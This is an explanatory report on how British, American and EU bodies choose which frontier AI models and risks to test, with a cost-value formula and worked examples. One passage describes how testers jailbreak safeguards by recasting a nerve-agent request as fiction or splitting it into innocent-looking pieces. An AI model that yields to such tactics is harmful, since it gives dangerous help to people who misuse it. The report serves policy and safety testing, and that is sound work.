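# How governments allocate resources to assessing advanced AI models for national security and public safety risks

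## What government assessment of AI models is and who does it

Public bodies test advanced AI models to find out what harm the models could do or help someone do, and how well the protections against that harm work. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Governments concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. They try to do much of the testing before the developer releases the model, which is called pre-deployment testing.

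In November 2023, Britain and the United States each founded an institute to assess AI models. The British one, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had tested more than 30 models by July 2026, according to the annual report of its parent ministry (DSIT, 2026). No institute has the staff or time to test every model for every danger, so officials have to choose which models to test and for which dangers.

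### How testers examine a model

The simplest form of assessment is a question set. Experts write questions that bear on a dangerous skill, the model answers them, and testers compare its score with that of human specialists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this in biology and chemistry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched the expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and later beat it by up to 60 percent. It is hard to judge how worrying these scores are, because growing a virus takes manual skill and the ability to notice when a culture has gone wrong, which a written exam doesn't measure.

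Tasks for AI agents come closer to testing what a model can do in practice. An agent is a model that testers connect to tools, such as a command line or web browser, and leave to work through many steps alone. To test hacking, they can build an imitation computer network with planted weaknesses, tell the agent to break in, and record how far it gets. The AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. Models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks 9 percent of the time in late 2023 and 50 percent by the time of the trends report.

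Those figures are now out of date. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report from December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing. The testers had planned to keep using the test for several months.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because it can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Drawing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and it covers the tools and prompts that testers supply and the number of attempts they allow.

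Question sets and agent tasks measure a model's ability. A released model also has safeguards to stop it from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks. Testers try to get past these as a criminal would. A tester might ask for help with a nerve agent and, when the model refuses, recast the request as a scene in a novel or split it into pieces that each look innocent, recording how long it takes to get a useful answer. A method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. UK AISI's trends report found that safeguards were improving but still vulnerable to jailbreaks.

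Safeguards interfere with tests of a model's abilities, so developers often supply a copy with some or all of them removed. An alarming result on such a copy does not show that a member of the public could get the same help from the released product. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed this about the OpenAI models in the December results, and OpenAI said that it had released the model with stricter protections. Evaluators need a separate test to find out whether those protections hold.

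Officials usually want to know, though, how much more a person could do with a model than with the tools they already had. This difference is called uplift, and measuring it requires a trial with human participants. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomized trial that UK AISI commissioned, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without.

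*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a similar comparison for lab work. Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to insert a supplied piece of DNA into E. coli bacteria and make the bacteria produce a marker peptide. Some had help from an AI reasoning model, while a control group had only the internet. UK AISI has also run studies, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone. Such trials give officials the most direct evidence about misuse, but they take the longest to produce results.

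### National security risks and public safety risks at scale

The risks fall roughly into two classes. National security risks are those where a model helps cause rare, very large harm, or harm to the state. Examples include a biological weapon, an attack on critical systems, and a hidden flaw in a foreign model. Public safety risks at scale are those where crime or ordinary use harms very many people, though each case may be small. These include fraud, sexual abuse imagery, and chatbot conversations that end in self-harm.

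Public statements tend to group national security and public safety risks together. In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with the British and American institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company promised to help "mitigate national security and large-scale public safety risks" and did not distinguish between the two. Its examples, AI-driven cyberattacks and other criminal misuse, could belong to either category. The British AI Security Institute's notice of the same deal, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, lists the two in the opposite order.

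The distinction between national security and public safety breaks down for cybercrime. The same skill lets a gang lock up a dentist's records for ransom and a hostile state shut down a hospital, and testing an AI model for that skill can't show who will use it. Often nobody can tell who was responsible even after an attack. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions cut millions of benefit claimants off from many online services. On the fifth day, TRT Haber reported, the services were still down and the government had not said who was behind the attack. Claimants lost the same services whoever did it, but the attack was a public safety matter if the attacker was a gang and a national security matter if it was a foreign intelligence service.

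American policy treats hacking as both a national security risk and a public safety risk. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns intelligence and security officials to measure models' cyber skills and directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI.

Outside cybercrime, the two classes are easier to tell apart, since a pathogen is clearly a different kind of risk from a chatbot's handling of a suicidal teenager. Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI covers how conversational systems treat users "in sensitive contexts", but the company listed nothing similar for its American agreement. Microsoft also argued that testing for both classes has to involve governments because they have expertise that companies lack. This argument is convincing for weapons, where much of the relevant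 knowledge is secret, but much weaker for fraud or self-harm, where the company can see how people use its product and the government mostly can't.

### The public bodies and their access to models

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Developers benefit from cooperating, since the institute has found a large number of vulnerabilities that OpenAI, Anthropic and others fixed before release, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

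American developers' willingness to share models with UK AISI has turned out to depend on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked them to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days.

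The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes how the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports. Here too, developers give access to their models voluntarily. The center's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations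 of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden flaws in foreign models.

The main agreements date from May 5, 2026, when the center, still called CAISI, signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the terms in outline:

- The center can evaluate models before release and go on assessing them afterwards.
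- Testing can take place in classified settings.
- Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they send feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

NIST added that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It didn't list the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how thorough they were. Together with older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the deals covered five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the older agreements made no provision for telling the public about the testing.

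Executive Order 14409 brought the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, into this work in June 2026. The agency's director uses a classified measure of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can decline to give access, but they cannot opt out of the assessment or the label, as Breaking Defense (2026) observed. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the agency's deputy director has said he wants access to all the models. The White House has nonetheless excluded open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the testing program.

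Only the EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission with about 125 staff, can compel a developer to cooperate. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the office demand information from developers of general-purpose models under Article 91 and, if that information is insufficient, evaluate a model itself under Article 92. The office made its first formal requests at the end of that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can back these requests with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million and can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

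Sources disagree on whether this power covers unreleased models. Stan wrote that it does. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act in principle exempts research and testing before a model enters the market, and four members of the European Parliament have complained that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission's spokesman replied, in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's market. That covers tests that have already gone wrong, but does little to help officials examine a model beforehand.

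So far, legal power has not determined who gets to test models. UK AISI has no such power and has tested dozens. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The comparison is a little unfair, since part of that wait may have come before the EU's powers began in August. US testing may also be less voluntary than the term suggests. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that, ten days after the June order, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, and the company switched both off for all customers. Other developers will have noticed this as they decide whether to volunteer for testing.

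### What money alone does not buy

Governments assessing AI models are short of skilled staff, security clearances, computing power, access to unreleased models, and time before release. Money helps with some of these shortages much more than others. In October 2026 the British government pledged another £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even a month earlier, that money would not have restored access to any of the models that the White House had asked developers to withhold.

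A good tester has to know how to get the most out of a frontier model and know the subject being tested, such as virology or breaking into networks. Few people know both, and the developers want to hire them too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with attracting top technical people to government despite paying less than the private sector. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). CAISSI also has turnover that higher salaries would not fix. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes departures, a director whom the government hired and fired within days in April, and a successor who resigned after a few months.

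Security clearances further limit who can do this work. The NSA's measure of hacking ability is secret, so experts without a clearance can neither run it nor check it, and vetting takes time whatever the budget. Assessors also need secure rooms and computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends federally funded research centers as assessors partly because they already have the facilities and technical staff.

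Computing power is the input that money buys most directly, and spending too little on it distorts results. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", a warning summarized in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). By its own account, the institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. But when a developer keeps an unreleased model on its own servers, the testers can run only as much as the developer allows. The $50 run in December also suggests that computing isn't always the main constraint. UK AISI lost a test that day that it had expected to last for months, and building the next one takes skilled people.

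Time is the hardest resource to add. The American framework allows at most 30 days before a covered model goes to other trusted partners, and an interruption like Britain's 17-day one would use up more than half of that. Testers can run question sets and many agent tasks in that time if they have them ready, but uplift trials take longer. RAND's ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the Los Alamos researchers warn that such studies can take months to plan and run. More staff would not shorten the trials to 30 days, so a government that wants to know how much a new model helps people has to test them on an older model and extrapolate, or get its answer after the new one is out.

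## Ranking the risks that compete for assessment

A testing team that can't cover every danger must decide which to assess first. The obvious way to rank them is by expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises organizations to rank risks this way and divide their efforts in proportion.

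That advice is about reducing risks, though, and a test reduces a risk only if somebody acts differently because of the result. An official could spend a year measuring the largest danger on the list and change nothing, because the developer was going to release the model anyway or no available safeguard would have helped.

### Six criteria and a formula

For each risk, an official can start with six questions:

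1. How large would the harm be?
2. How likely is it in a given year?
3. How much does AI add to it?
4. Would a test result change anybody's decision?
5. Would someone else run the test anyway?
6. Can a test of a model measure the risk at all?

The third question matters because most of these harms exist without AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a skeptical review, describes a RAND experiment in which 45 people planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones. The review's point that biological knowledge is only one step toward an attack has held up better.

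Governments have the best case for testing where companies lack the knowledge or the incentive to do it themselves. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that companies lack both when the risk is to national security. By contrast, industry already tests general abilities well, so a staffing plan for the American testing center from IFP, another think tank, assigns few people to those tests. The center would still run some as an independent check.

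The sixth question excludes some of the gravest risks from the list. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked the concentration of power and competition between developers among the five most severe AI risks. No test of a model can measure either risk, and governments have other tools for both, such as competition policy.

The answers go into a formula:

value of a test = expected harm × chance that the result changes a decision × share of the harm that the new decision averts

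The first three questions give the expected harm that AI adds. The other three concern the chance that the result changes a decision. That chance is low if a developer would have run the same test anyway, or if the test is too crude to detect the danger. The share of that harm averted depends on what anyone can do after an alarming result. A developer can tighten the filters on a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

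Officials then compare the value with the resources required. They can measure those resources in dollars, and IFP estimates that a technical staff-year in the American government costs about $350,000, including salary and overheads. Staff-years are often the better unit, since skilled people are harder to find than money.

### What a result is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a test instead of without one.

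Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model released without extra safeguards would cause $1 billion in harm. The safeguards would prevent all of that harm, but they would cost users $200 million in lost usefulness whether or not the model was dangerous. Without a test, officials would allow the release without the safeguards, because the expected harm of $100 million is less than the $200 million cost of preventing it. With a perfect test, they would require safeguards only if the model was dangerous, at an expected cost of 10 percent of $200 million, or $20 million. The test would reduce the expected loss from $100 million to $20 million, so it is worth $80 million.

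Even a perfect test is worth nothing if the release will go ahead whatever it shows. A test that catches only half of dangerous models is worth $40 million if its result can change the release decision.

The formula gives the same answer when officials use the harm that would follow an alarming result if nobody acted on it, which here is $1 billion. Multiplying that by 10 percent and by a share of 100 percent gives $100 million, and subtracting the $20 million expected cost of safeguards leaves $80 million. An official who instead used the average harm across dangerous and harmless models, $100 million, would get a gross value of only $10 million and might cancel a good test.

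The formula also leaves out the value of finding that a model is harmless. If officials had thought the chance of danger was 50 percent, they would have required safeguards without a test, at a cost of $200 million. A perfect test would halve that cost on average, because harmless models would not need the safeguards. Developers who complain about needless restrictions have a reason to want such tests, and an official who counts only averted harm will undervalue them.

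### A worked example

The table applies the formula to four programs. All the inputs are invented. "Emotional dependence" means harm to people who come to rely on a chatbot as a companion.

| Program | Yearly harm | Chance of changing a decision | Share of harm averted | Staff-years | Value | Value per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | $10bn | 5% | 20% | 10 | $100m | $10m |
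| Cyber | $5bn | 20% | 10% | 5 | $100m | $20m |
| Emotional dependence | $2bn | 30% | 10% | 4 | $60m | $15m |
| Fraud | $20bn | 5% | 2% | 4 | $20m | $5m |

In this example, fraud causes the most harm and emotional dependence the least. However, assessing cyber risks yields the most value per staff-year, and assessing fraud yields the least. A test of a model would seldom change what anyone did about fraud, and when it did, the change would avert only 2 percent of the harm. A bank might do far more good by spending the same money on delaying suspicious payments.

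Now suppose the team has 15 staff-years and can't run part of a program. An official who chose programs in order of value per staff-year would pick cyber and emotional dependence, have only six staff-years left, too few for biology, and add fraud instead. Those three programs are worth $180 million and leave two staff-years unused. Biology and cyber together use all 15 staff-years and are worth $200 million. Value per staff-year is therefore a good first guide, but when programs are large and can't be divided, the official has to compare whole combinations.

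If the chance that a biological result changes a decision doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the biology program's value rises to $200 million and it ties with cyber at $20 million per staff-year. With 15 staff-years, the best choice is still biology and cyber. A team of 10, however, should switch from cyber and emotional dependence, worth $160 million together, to biology alone. A fall in the chance matters more to the larger team, because below 4 percent biology and cyber are worth less than the other three programs. Nobody can estimate officials' behavior precisely enough to tell 4 percent from 5.

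These programs compete because staff are scarce. Money hardly affects the choice, since 15 staff-years cost a little over $5 million at IFP's figure, and even the fraud program would repay its cost 14 times over.

The example also assumes each program is equally useful from its first month to its last, which is rarely true. Programs usually have diminishing returns because the first testers on a risk can answer the most important questions, and later ones refine the answers. Suppose five staff-years on biology yielded $70 million and the next five only $30 million. The team could then run half the biology program along with cyber and emotional dependence, yielding $230 million from 14 staff-years. Asking each program's head what they would do with half the staff may reveal a better option than any choice between whole programs.

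Adding staff brings diminishing returns sooner for some risks than for others. IFP judges that work on detecting hidden flaws in models could absorb many more staff before returns diminish, because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

### Estimating the harm

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate harm from a test result. It estimates how much AI might raise the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. It assumes that a trial has shown AI enabling an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesize influenza, and that expert judges have found AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

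Righetti's model has six inputs. The first is the number of people at each level of training, from biologists with laboratory doctorates down to the general public. The next three are the share who could make a virus, the share whom existing defenses would stop, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. He based his estimates on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

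In his central estimate, AI raises the number of people who could engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) put their own numbers into the model and got a smaller rise in the yearly chance, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

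The ranges around these figures are wide. Righetti's 90 percent range for yearly deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000. He points out that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions with similar models, and that many specialists want any such calculation to come with a qualitative account of the threat. His own calculation covers only lone attackers, so an official would need separate estimates for states and for agents such as anthrax. Still, a reader who disagrees with the result can see which of the six inputs to dispute, which a ranking of "high" or "severe" doesn't allow.

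Surveys of forecasters are a cheaper way to get numerical estimates. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about biological risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

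The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or at 1.5 percent if AI had matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

If the experts had meant their conditional estimates literally, forecasts of the risk should then have risen about fivefold. But when the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, the median forecast was still 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader definition of the disaster. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that officials shouldn't count on experts to revise their forecasts as they said they would.

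Officials can use the same study to estimate the share of harm that a new decision could avert. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell by about two-thirds, to 0.4 percent, if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A single test would rarely lead to both measures, so officials should assume a much smaller share for one test.

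### Estimating whether a result would change anything

Officials can ask forecasters to predict a test's results before anyone runs it. Parry, Williams and colleagues tried this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, using a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from the summer of 2025.

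Beforehand, 77 forecasters predicted the result. Their median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions, and superforecasters made the most accurate.

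The result of the eight-week trial with 153 people surprised most of the forecasters but changed their risk estimates only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If officials required new safeguards only at a hypothetical threshold of 0.5 percent, the trial would not have changed their decision.

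The forecasters said their median estimate would be 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial instead found a success rate of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without. But their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was only 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

If these forecasts are right, a repeat looks like a poor use of staff. But they deserve some suspicion, because forecasters in this field have erred in both directions. They expected AI to develop its written virology skills years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. An official therefore can't correct the forecasts by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

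The exercise is still worth copying. Officials can estimate the second number in the formula by writing down beforehand which result would make them act, then asking outsiders how likely that result is. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend the first step in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, where they call for governments and developers to tie each test to a threshold and a response agreed in advance. If officials can't name any such threshold, the chance that the test will lead them to act is close to zero.

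### What expert rankings can and can't do

Comparisons across many kinds of AI risk usually rest on opinion. Saeri and colleagues ran one of the largest, a three-round survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants anonymously give ratings and reasons, see the others' responses, and can then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks over the five years from late 2025 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

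Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first at 3.49 on a five-point scale. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. A gap of 0.05 is too small to justify moving staff from one program to another. The estimated chances of catastrophe differed more, at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 12.8 percent for false information, but their margins of error overlapped.

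The percentages look high, and Saeri and colleagues give reasons for caution. They recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The survey also left out how easily anyone could reduce each risk, which an official choosing tests needs to know.

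The categories are also too broad for planning tests. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons program and a lone criminal using an ordinary chatbot, and a testing team would need different people for each.

Rankings also depend on the question asked. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth, but it ranked twentieth by severity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the 169 forecasters in an earlier tournament, held in 2022, considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. This order differs from what the institutes' tests alone would suggest. The institutes may still be right to test for biology, since a smaller risk may be easier to reduce.

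Lists like these are most useful for catching omissions. If a risk scores highly with 272 experts but no program covers it, someone should be able to explain why.

### Choosing within a risk

Biology alone is too large a subject to test completely. Pannu and colleagues argue that testers should begin with abilities that could help someone create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, such as making a virus spread more easily. They reason that a toxin or a non-contagious germ harms a limited number of people, while a contagious one can keep spreading. They acknowledge that this departs from normal laboratory safety practice, which focuses more on common, less serious accidents.

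They also want tests to cover abilities instead of a list of named pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it misses anything new and can make people feel safer than they are. They base this argument on decades of policy on risky research, not on a survey or experiment. Others have built on it in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), which uses the same abilities to sort biological data into five levels. The lowest level has no restrictions and includes the vast majority of data.

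*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) instead gives top priority to abilities that get around an existing safeguard or reduce human oversight. One example is rewriting a gene so that it still works but no longer matches the sequences that DNA sellers screen for. If a test shows that a model can defeat a particular safeguard, officials know which one to repair, so the result is more likely to change a decision. Pannu and colleagues' approach is better at keeping attention on the worst outcomes. A team could combine the two by starting with abilities that would help cause a pandemic and first testing those that defeat a defense already in use.

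Quick sorting can reduce the number of tools that need expensive tests. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed 57 advanced AI tools for biology. They rated 13 red (high concern) and 15 amber (follow-up assessment case by case), according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. About half the tools needed no further work. The review covered a single point in time, but RAND is building a version it can update continuously, in which software screens the tools first and experts check what it flags.

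### Where the method goes wrong

The most serious weakness is that people have to guess the probabilities. Among the forecasters in the Active Site survey, the middle half of estimates for a large outbreak ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. Multiplying three uncertain numbers makes the result even more uncertain. Two competent officials could put the same risk at opposite ends of the table without either making an identifiable mistake.

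Officials also have an interest in how these estimates turn out. A team that wants to keep its biology program can put the chance that its assessments will change a decision at 6 percent instead of 3, and no outsider could show that the estimate was wrong. A written threshold helps because it records what the team said it would do, so the team can later check whether it did it.

Defenders of the formula can rightly point out that officials who refuse to guess still allocate staff, and that their allocations then contain hidden guesses. This is a reason to use the formula to find out which assumptions matter, but not to treat a $20 million gap between two programs as real.

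Another problem is that a very large harm can decide the ranking even when its probability is very small. Righetti's figures imply a value of about $8 million per death, which puts his range for yearly deaths at about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion. The low end matches the invented harm figure in the worked example. At the high end, with the other inputs unchanged, the biology program would be worth $25 billion, more than 100 times the other three programs combined.

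The problem gets worse with more extreme scenarios. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, or more than $60 billion in harm, three times the harm from fraud in the example. Nobody can tell from the evidence whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, yet the choice between them decides whether the risk ranks near the top or the bottom of the list.

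One response is to ignore risks below some probability, or to cap the harm that can enter the formula. This keeps the ranking from depending on a number that nobody can check. One objection is that governments test models in large part because of possible catastrophes. CNAS argues that waiting for comprehensive evidence would leave society exposed, because effective defenses take time to develop. A cap is also arbitrary, and one set below a million deaths would treat a million deaths the same as a hundred million.

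A more practical safeguard is to require a description of how the model could lead to the harm, including at least one step that a test can measure. Righetti's lone attacker scenario meets that requirement, but an assertion that AI might kill everyone does not. Officials can also rank the programs twice, with and without the extreme cases. If biology comes out ahead both times, they don't have to settle the argument over those cases.

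The formula also directs staff towards risks that are easy to measure. A hacking test has a clear result because the agent either breaks into the network or doesn't. Emotional dependence is harder to test because it develops over months of conversations that a testing team can't easily imitate. A clear result is more likely to change a decision, so cyber gets a higher score and more staff, who build better tests, which raise the score again the next year. A risk that nobody can yet measure gets no staff, so the tests needed to measure it don't get built.

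This is partly sensible, since a team shouldn't run tests that can't find anything, but it's a mistake to judge the building of a new test by what it will yield this year. IFP expects that good tests can run for many years before they need major changes, which would spread the cost of building them over a long period. That looks optimistic for hacking, given the early loss of UK AISI's cyber test in December, but it may hold for slower-moving subjects. Officials can keep test-building separate from test-running and judge test-building by the decisions it could inform over several years.

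### Minimum shares and choices that survive a bad guess

A minimum share guarantees some staff for each risk or group of risks, regardless of the formula's result. It protects against a bad estimate and retains staff who would notice if a neglected risk grew.

The worked example shows how much this can cost. If a minister requires at least one program on consumer harms, either emotional dependence or fraud, the best choice with 15 staff-years is cyber, emotional dependence and fraud, worth $180 million instead of $200 million. The rule costs $20 million, a tenth of the total, and excludes biology. If the minister also requires biology, the best choice is biology and emotional dependence, worth $160 million, which excludes cyber.

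A small guarantee can be worse than none. Giving two staff-years to a biology program that needs 10 creates only the appearance of coverage. Guarantees are also hard to withdraw because people come to defend each one, and a team that gave one to every risk on a list of 24 would have little left to allocate. They make most sense when they are few, large enough to support useful work, and set to expire unless renewed.

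The other approach is to choose an option that does tolerably well under several sets of assumptions. The next table shows the two leading combinations from the worked example under three guesses about how likely a biological result is to change a decision.

| Combination | At 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and cyber | $120m | $200m | $300m |
| Cyber, emotional dependence and fraud | $180m | $180m | $180m |

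An official could fairly call either choice cautious. One who wants the best worst case should choose the three programs, which are worth $180 million whatever happens. To avoid a large missed opportunity, an official should instead choose biology and cyber, which would be worth at most $60 million less than the three programs, at 1 percent, and could be worth $120 million more, at 10 percent.

The answer also depends on who draws up the scenarios. If they leave out the 1 percent column, biology ranks first under either rule. If they use Righetti's $100 billion for the yearly harm from biology at the 5 percent guess, the missed opportunity grows to $920 million, so the problem of vast harms returns in another form. Officials should settle on the scenarios before seeing which combination each one favors, preferably with someone from outside the team.

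Cyber is in both combinations, so a team in this example could start hiring for cyber immediately and continue debating biology while the new staff began work.

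## Dividing effort between national security and public safety at scale

The ranking method compares individual programs, such as biology and fraud. Ministers in Britain and the United States first made a broader decision about which class of harm their institute should look for. They announced it when they renamed the institutes, and left officials to rank the risks within that class.

### How Britain and the United States drew the line

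Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with the stated aim of exploring all the risks of AI, including social harms, according to eWeek. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

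Fraud and child abuse are public safety risks, despite the institute's new name. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on issues such as how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Britain therefore kept working on public safety risks that involve criminals but dropped some of the others.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said his department would instead address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country, and warned that harm might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

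It's hard to say how much the institute's work changed. Kyle said it wouldn't, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Some research on ordinary use has continued. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked, in five languages and in text and speech. Its work with Microsoft on chatbots and users in sensitive contexts also falls outside the minister's list of risks. Research of this kind is easy to cut when budgets are tight, since no minister has promised it.

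The American change came in June 2025 and went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set the center's focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security. The department also told the center to compare American and rival systems, look for malign foreign influence, and guard against "burdensome" regulation abroad. The statement does not mention fraud, abuse imagery or self-harm. The partner agencies it names deal with defense, energy, homeland security, science policy and intelligence, and none is a consumer protection agency.

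The mandate lists hacking and biological and chemical weapons only as examples, so the center can assess other risks, but nothing requires it to. The mandate that NIST published under the center's latest name is almost the same, except that it uses "SI" instead of "AI". Executive Order 14409 then added a testing program only for hacking.

Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and global competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as the same core mission under a new name. Both descriptions fit, because the government kept testing for dangerous abilities but changed its reasons for doing so.

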